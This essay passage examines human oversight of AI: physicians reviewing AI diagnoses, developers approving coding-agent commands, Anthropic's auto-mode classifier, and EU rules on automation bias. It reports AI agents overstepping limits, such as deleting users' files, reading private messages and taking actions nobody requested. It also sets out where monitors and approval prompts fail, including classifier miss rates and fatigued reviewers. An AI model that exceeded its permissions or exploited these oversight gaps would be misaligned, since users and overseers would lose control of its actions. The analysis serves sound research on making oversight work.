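If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% would average 80% and turn the light red. Ratings of 99%, 98% and 97% would only turn it orange. The registered design errs on the side of caution because a green light requires all three models' ratings to be 100%.

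The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also generated the advice, so only the other two were independent of it.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. In the 2025 trial, wrong advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. The two trials used different models and physicians, but if they were comparable, the nudge would have recovered a little over half of that loss, with an interval from a tenth to nearly all of it. The 2026 paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers plan to release the participants' data when a journal publishes the paper.

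The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. The gain there could also have been larger and partly offset by a loss in the other three, where an orange or red light might have discouraged physicians from following good advice. A hospital would need to know which happened, since most of the recommendations its physicians see will presumably be right.

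### Better judgment or a second machine

Physicians who saw a red light may have reviewed the patient's history and reasoned through the case, or they may simply have trusted the light over the recommendation and so relied on three machines instead of one. Either response would raise the average score.

If physicians rejected every recommendation with a red light and accepted all others, their detection rate and false override rate would depend only on the light. The hospital would not need physicians to catch errors, because the software could withhold those recommendations itself.

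The marking scheme gives some reason to think that physicians did more than this. A red light doesn't contain a diagnosis, so physicians who reject a recommendation score nothing unless they come up with other diagnoses, the evidence for each and the next steps. If the light caused the gain, the physicians must therefore have supplied at least part of the better answer themselves. Most likely, the models detected the wrong recommendations and the physicians worked out the diagnoses, which would be a sensible division of labour as long as the models detect errors well.

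An experiment could test whether physicians use a red light as a prompt to think or simply obey it. The light would be deliberately wrong in some cases, all with invented patients so that nobody is harmed. When a red light appears beside good advice, physicians who stop to think should lose a few minutes but still reach the right diagnosis, while those who obey it would reject the advice and do worse. A green light beside a planted error would be an even harder test, because it would show whether physicians still look for errors when the light indicates none.

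The researchers also gave the accuracy figure and the light together as a single nudge, so the trial cannot show whether the light was necessary. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) predicted in their protocol that red lights would help more than orange ones. If red lights did help more, that would be evidence that the light mattered, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case.

Planted errors may also make the light look more effective than it would be in a hospital. When researchers alter a recommendation, the model that wrote the original can often detect the error. Models have more trouble detecting their own mistakes, and other models may share those mistakes, since companies train these systems on much of the same text. Suppose each of three models misses 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, all three will miss the same error less than 3% of the time. If they miss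 the same errors, all three will fail together 30% of the time, and the physician will see a confident rating beside a wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automatic alarms.

### Judging first while the AI gets worse

In all these experiments the AI was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Real systems can deteriorate, for instance when a hospital replaces its scanners, and the reviewer is supposed to notice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a study of this problem that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

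The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

If reliability means the share of right classifications, the physicians overrode the AI too often when it was good and not often enough when it was useless. Accepting every classification in the first block would have scored about 90%, so the physicians made the results worse by overriding the AI. In the last block, accepting every classification would have scored zero. With *a* = 0, every correct answer is a successful override, so a final accuracy of 58% means that the physicians rejected at least 58% of the wrong classifications.

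In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display, so the physicians had conflicting evidence as well as wrong advice from the AI. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore be due to the conflicting evidence. Testing physicians on the same mismatched recordings without AI would show how much.

Some of the physicians had to record their own judgment before they saw the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing. According to Neely, this did not improve their performance, and in the last block the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues on judging defendants had suggested that judging first would help.

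It is unclear why judging first would make physicians less accurate. One possible explanation is that an AI that is always wrong disagrees with every right first answer and, if there are only two possible answers, agrees with every wrong one. Physicians who have just committed to a wrong answer then get what looks like independent confirmation, while those who were right get a reason to doubt themselves. In a hypothetical case where 70% of first answers are right and physicians abandon a quarter of those, final accuracy is 52.5%. The result could also be due to chance, because splitting 48 physicians into two groups leaves few in each.

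One result like this is not enough reason to give up on cognitive forcing. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the AI's failure was much more abrupt than most real failures. The researchers call the study initial evidence. Still, adding a "your diagnosis first" box to every screen makes more work in every case, and it may not improve decisions.

Even an attentive physician would find it hard to notice a gradual decline in an AI's accuracy. Suppose a physician sees 20 cases and can tell for certain which of the AI's answers are right. An AI with 60% accuracy will get about 12 right and one with 50% accuracy about 10, but either number will often be off by two or more by chance. Over 2,000 cases, the same systems would get about 1,200 and 1,000 right, and those totals would rarely be off by more than 50. A hospital that tracks all these cases can therefore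 detect a decline that no single physician could, provided somebody checks which answers were right.

The study also recommends monitoring by the organisation across thousands of decisions. Neely would go further by having institutions plant known errors in reviewers' work and measure how many the reviewers catch. This would give a detection rate directly, without reopening old cases. A hospital, though, would need a safe way to withdraw each planted error before a physician acted on it. The errors would also have to appear at a realistic rate, because people who expect a wrong answer in every second case, as in the trials in Pakistan, will probably look harder than people who expect one a month.

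## Software developers approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work and can act on the developer's computer. To fix a bug, it might search the project, edit several files, run the tests and try again if they fail. An agent's command takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas a wrong diagnosis does no harm until a physician acts on it. The command can delete files or expose a password, and the finished code may show no trace of either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

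Many agents stop and ask permission before some of their actions. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. The prompt shows the command, and the developer can approve it, refuse it or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. If the developer does nothing, the agent waits, which is safe. But approving is the easiest way to get on with the work, much as accepting is the easiest way past a consent screen. Refusing may also mean working out what the agent should do instead.

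A session can involve hundreds of commands and file operations. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes the second figure as a sign that many users click through prompts without reading them.

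They may well do so, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. If one prompt in 1,000 were for a dangerous command and the rest were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, which is more than the real users did. Developers also often refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

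The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The figure also leaves out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. These figures are better evidence that people find the prompts tiresome, because these users deliberately got rid of them.

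### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic also tested how often people catch a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

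The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI system that checks an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
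| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This is much more informative than the approval rate, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous and could calculate a detection rate. Adding the human check to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful.

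Testers also stopped a smaller share of the planted commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline. However, Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the planted prompt was randomized. If it was not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

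Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had all stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have stopped about 17% of the commands instead of 13.6%. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore not have made these testers a good safeguard.

The setting may have made participants less careful than developers are at work. They had no project of their own to lose, and some of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in a controlled environment where an agent can do little damage. Approving a strange command in someone else's test environment is not unreasonable. However, people who know they are being evaluated might also try harder than usual. The 13.6% detection rate is good evidence that a prompt can fail badly, but it is not a reliable estimate of the rate among engineers overseeing their own company's database.

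### The classifier's false blocks

The August announcement gives no false-block rate for this test. That is a serious gap, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The March post gives figures for an earlier version, in which a fast filter checked each action and a slower check then reconsidered whatever the filter had flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second check brought this down to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions the system missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

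Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, a classifier with these error rates would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Five false blocks for each dangerous action stopped is probably acceptable, though it would not be if every error were equally harmful. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user, so a false block may delay the work by a minute, whereas a deleted database can do far more damage.

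This assumes that the August version has similar error rates, which the announcement does not establish. According to the announcement, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block at Gusto, one of the companies using the system. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. A count of blocks cannot show that unless someone checks how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

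### Why users reject plans

Claude Code can also show users a plan before it starts work. Anthropic says users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Users seem to behave differently depending on what they are reviewing, rather than simply agreeing with the software out of habit.

A plan might be easier to judge than a single command because it arrives before the work begins and describes the whole approach, so the developer can compare it with the original request. A request to approve a single command interrupts the developer's other work, and the command's purpose may be unclear without the commands before it. Reviewing every command carefully also takes much longer. At ten seconds each, 100 commands take nearly 17 minutes, so a developer who spent three minutes reviewing the plan instead would save almost 14.

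But the 39% is an override rate too. Nobody planted mistakes in the plans, so it is unknown how many bad plans users accept. Plans may need changing more often than commands, and rejecting a plan may be the normal way to ask for a revision. Even if a plan is sensible, some of the later steps may not be. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

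An experiment could measure how much the unit of review matters by planting the same mistake, such as deleting a folder the user needs, in a plan for half the participants and in a single command for the other half.

### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Harmless actions now go ahead without a prompt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

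People who had already set a different default kept it, though some might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Team administrators' settings also stayed in force. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud service still had to turn on auto mode themselves, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for the Pro, Max and Team plans.

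With permission prompts, the user decides whether each action is acceptable. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier makes most of these decisions, using criteria that the company writes and users can adjust. Users mainly make their decisions earlier, when they choose the mode and tell the software which systems to trust. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems.

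It is less clear whether responsibility also shifts to the company. When a user approves a dangerous command, the company can point to the user's approval. When the classifier allows one, the company's own software made the decision, but the damage is still on the user's machine, and the announcement does not specify who is responsible. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that users of AI agents can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share responsibility for oversight. Auto mode is a partial step in that direction because it gives the builder more of the oversight work.

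Anthropic sells the product and ran the test, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It says that auto mode users among its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. It also designed the prompts on which the testers did so badly. A clearer prompt might have helped them and reduced the classifier's advantage. Outside firms attacked the classifier to look for weaknesses, but Anthropic itself compared it with human reviewers.

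The company supports that comparison with data from real use. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

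Anthropic has also published less flattering figures. In its March post, it calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who does check every action carefully. The dispute is mostly about how many people do this.

### What developers say about their own care

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

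Even so, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers had a detection rate of 13.6%. They were different people in a different setting, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of reviewers' claims about their own diligence.

Salerno and colleagues also warn software companies against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some experimental systems learn from a user's past answers which requests to allow in future. If a tired developer approves the same kind of request fifty times without paying attention, such a system could start allowing those requests permanently.

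Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found little sign that those who check an agent's code thoroughly are equally careful about its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that chance could explain. Developers can look at code whenever they like and see exactly what has changed, but when they answer an approval prompt they have to predict what a command will do. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents had done.

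Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Something about the person or their work probably explains both the awareness and the lighter review, since learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. The researchers suggest that some developers watch the agent as it works instead of scrutinising its requests.

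Neither survey used a random sample, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had answered implausibly quickly. It is also sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely, and the surveys cannot separate those approvals from the dangerous ones.

### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, for example buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

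One group had to allow or refuse each action individually. A second group had a model that let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the group. A third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | People | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them |
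|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model decides or asks | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from the group that decided on every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the model group was not after correction for multiple comparisons. The main reason is that the people who wrote rules rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had personally approved 133.

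The group with 10.9 prompts was less careful than the group with 18, which suggests that too many prompts are not the whole problem. However, even 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody much. Perhaps people who have written their own rules feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment cannot show whether that is the reason.

Some of these approvals were probably harmless. All 31 rule-writers who saw the agent's request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would welcome the help. Yan counted an action as overreach if it fell outside the assigned task, whether or not the person wanted it. The participants saw plain descriptions of everyday actions, with no real money or messages at stake, so the results may not apply to developers.

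### Prompts that show the wrong thing

A developer who reads every approval prompt may still lack the information to answer it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a common name for running an agent without prompts.) They judged that problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, a prompt had lacked necessary information, usually because it showed a command but not which files the command would change. A few reports involved both problems.

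People who lose files are more likely to write about their experience than people who don't, so these counts don't measure how often review fails. They do show that some failures had little to do with laziness. Passi and Singh make the same point about other controls, such as a pause button, which is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They argue that stepping in only helps if a person understands the system, can see what it is doing and has real control over it.

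Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval later and less often. In their experimental system, an agent's changes become permanent only when the user accepts them, after reviewing them together at the end and seeing which files have changed. During the work, the system prompts the user mainly about actions that cannot be undone, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts and interrupted the user less. In another 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision.

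These tests show that the software works, but they don't show that people review a large batch well. People may not, since 55% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study found it difficult to review large changes or changes to several files. If one very large question replaces 100 small ones, the user may still approve it without reading it. The best size is presumably somewhere in between, perhaps one review for each meaningful part of the job.

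Wu and colleagues suggest sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead without approval, risky ones need it and some are always blocked. They also want each prompt to preview what an action will change, and agents to make their actions reversible. Developers already sort requests informally; in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A system that asked only about those requests might get better answers, but its users would never see a dangerous action it had misclassified as low-risk. None of the researchers has yet tested whether risk-based prompts lead to better decisions.

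### Whether agents erode the skills needed to oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues build on Bainbridge's argument. They say that better prompts will not be enough, because using agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. In their account, an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user starts to approve by habit. The user also writes less code and investigates fewer problems from the beginning, so they gradually become worse at recognising bad actions, and beginners may never learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training later systems on feedback from poor overseers could reinforce the problem.

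Each step is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from studies of older forms of automation or of people using chatbots to write, and Mitchell and colleagues describe some of it as initial. The decline in Anthropic's test does not support the argument about skills, because people do not forget how to read a command during one session. To show that skills fade, researchers would need to follow developers for months and test them without the agent.

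Some evidence also suggests that experienced users change how they oversee an agent while still overseeing it. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Stopping an agent when it goes in the wrong direction may take more skill than answering every prompt. The records do not show whether these users interrupted at the right moments.

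Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents to add friction at a few well-chosen points and to help users catch up on what has happened before they decide. They ask employers to rotate people through oversight work, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them practising the underlying job. Auto mode partly conflicts with this advice because it removes friction almost everywhere. But users who approve commands without reading them get hardly any practice, so they should lose little skill when those prompts are removed. They lose more skill by no longer writing the code, which happens with or without the prompts.

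## European law: the duty to oversee and the warning about automation bias

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will soon require that people be able to oversee AI systems that rank job applicants, and it says those people should know about automation bias. Companies that use such systems in the EU will therefore have less freedom than Anthropic, which could replace most of its permission prompts with a classifier.

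### What Article 14 requires

The oversight rules in Article 14 cover only "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are part of products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

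- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it

Under Article 26(2), the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

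Neither article sets a minimum review time per case or requires overriding a recommendation to be as easy as accepting it. A reviewer who can accept in one click but must give a written reason to override is still able to override. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't "effective", but the Act doesn't settle the point. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces, but that ban protects platform users, not employees.

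Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are probably the main users.

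None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS). Some systems already on the market get a further grace period, whose scope the amendment also clarified (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The wording of Article 14 apparently did not change, because the Commission's updated text marks amended passages and there are no marks in that article.

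### One bias, named without explanation

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. They believe Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history barely explains why it was included. The European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, and had cited experiments showing that keeping a person in the loop can give an AI more autonomy than its intended supporting role. The final preamble omits both points.

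Reviewers can also distrust an algorithm too much, which is called algorithm aversion, or follow only the advice that confirms what they already believe. A provider that worried only about automation bias might design its system to make reviewers doubt everything, for instance by attaching a warning to every output. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected when reviewers overturned correct decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of error because it at least leaves a person in control. That choice would be defensible, but nobody in the legislative process seems to have argued for it openly.

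Their other main criticism is that Article 14 tells the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the provider controls only the software and its instructions. The deployer controls workload, staffing, training and the consequences of an override. Even if Poland's profiling software had come with an excellent warning about automation bias, the clerks would still have been short of time and had reason to fear their supervisors.

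Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to provide training and support can be read to include awareness of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26(2) does not mention the bias. They also fear that providers will treat their own duty as just sending a notice. The evidence on warnings and training gives little reason to expect a notice to help much, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong diagnoses.

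Some systems may be exempt from the duty. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make such a system influential whatever the provider intended. However, the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, so the gap is narrower than their objection suggests.

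Proving a breach would be hard too, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision does not show that a reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also warns that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit such requirements.

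In some cases nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, which breaks the promise. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who lets the result stand may be deferring to the software or may have sensibly concluded that groups of ten are too small to judge by.

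They propose that the technical standards now being drafted for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. A standard could contain a checklist of known causes and remedies. Ideally, they would like experiments to test each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that lawmakers will demand something so expensive.

### When a person's decision counts as automated

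Human reviewers already matter in law under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

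If any human approval took a decision outside Article 22, an institution could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every automated result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. It argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

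Such a high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias, but proof of bias matters less under Article 22, which protects people from having a machine decide about them. A bank that sensibly follows an excellent scoring system still lets that system decide.

As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, the decision can count as automated even if the bank employee had real power to depart from the score. They conclude that an institution could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR applies whether or not the software counts as AI, and they doubt that SCHUFA's own scoring would count as AI.

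The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed token human review in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Uber had to explain what its reviewers had done, which mattered because, as Laux and Ruschemeier write, it is almost impossible to prove from outside whether a person really made a decision.

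The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared in 2026.

### The assumptions behind the safeguard

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is sceptical of human review. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines and rejects the assumptions that make a reviewer look like a reliable safeguard, but offers no legal interpretation.

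Many systems have no mechanism for handing over control when they meet a case they cannot deal with, and even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on. The EDPS also says that even when a person supervises, the process is in effect automated if that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

The EDPS also says that reviewers do not always have the authority to disagree. It reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or forbade clerks from overriding the profiling algorithm, which would help explain why clerks there very rarely did so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many went out without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

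Explanations do not eliminate automation bias either. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that predicted reoffending. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias but gives no figures on the tool's accuracy, which makes the example weaker than some of its others.

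It says that reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to disagree and the right intentions for oversight to work. A provider can build the first two into its software. The other two depend largely on the employer, so Article 14 does least to secure them.

### An experiment on discriminatory AI

The EDPS rejects the assumption that people can make up for a flawed system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this assumption for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asking whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated.

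The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers then used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" kind left both out.

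Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicant they picked had done well at addition or repaid generously. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Both AIs graded each applicant and showed how much each characteristic counted.

The professionals followed the two kinds equally, but did not follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier written that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

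The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. A reviewer can therefore reject much of an algorithm's advice and still pass on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over thousands of decisions.

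The researchers had also warned the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This warning was more specific than the general awareness that Article 14 calls for, but it did not prevent the effect. The experiment had no group without the warning, so the warning may have reduced the effect.

"Fair" here means only that the model leaves out gender, and such a model can still favour men through something related to gender, such as income. The applicants were also presented only as rows in a table, and some professionals said in follow-up interviews that they would normally rely on impressions the table did not contain. Participants in the interviews and workshops saw themselves as representing their employer, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Their responses are worrying for a law that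 relies on individual overseers to protect rights, though only 13 people took part.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that regulators should stop relying on individuals and look at the whole system, including what happens to the people it decides about. One practical step would be to give reviewers data on their own decisions, since the professionals complained that they never found out whether they had been right.

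### Green's case for evidence first

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green reached a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. He argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that because the policies assume they can, a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. In his view, the policies make such algorithms look acceptable without improving them, and let both the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm.

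Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The claim that poor oversight legitimises bad systems is a political argument, and experiments on reviewers cannot confirm it. But Cigna's defence fits the claim, since the company answered criticism of its bulk denials partly by saying that a physician reviewed them. A fair objection to Green's test is that it might block useful algorithms while leaving in place the unaided officials they would replace, whom nobody has tested either. The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm, for example, would never have had to pass such a test. An agency could meet this objection by testing its existing process in the same way.

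Poor evidence for routine review also does not justify abolishing the right to a human decision. When an institution relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Unlike in routine review of every output, the person affected starts the process, has a strong reason to find the mistake and may bring facts that the algorithm never had, such as an illness that explains a missed appointment.

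Whether or not human review makes decisions more accurate, someone who loses a benefit can reasonably want to put their case to a person who can understand it and has to answer for the result. Green's proposal is compatible with a right to do this, as long as the institution does not use the right to excuse a bad system. But the right does little for people who never complain. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so an institution that relied on appeals to find its errors would miss most of them.

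### How a deployer could test its reviewers

Suppose a benefits office has eight reviewers who each check 50 AI recommendations a day, and about 5% of the recommendations are wrong. The office wants to know its detection rate, *d*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override.

It could plant errors, as airports do. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells the screener straight away whether they caught or missed them. The number of planted errors needed, *n*, depends on the margin of error, *E*, that the office will accept. For 95% confidence:

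*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *E*²

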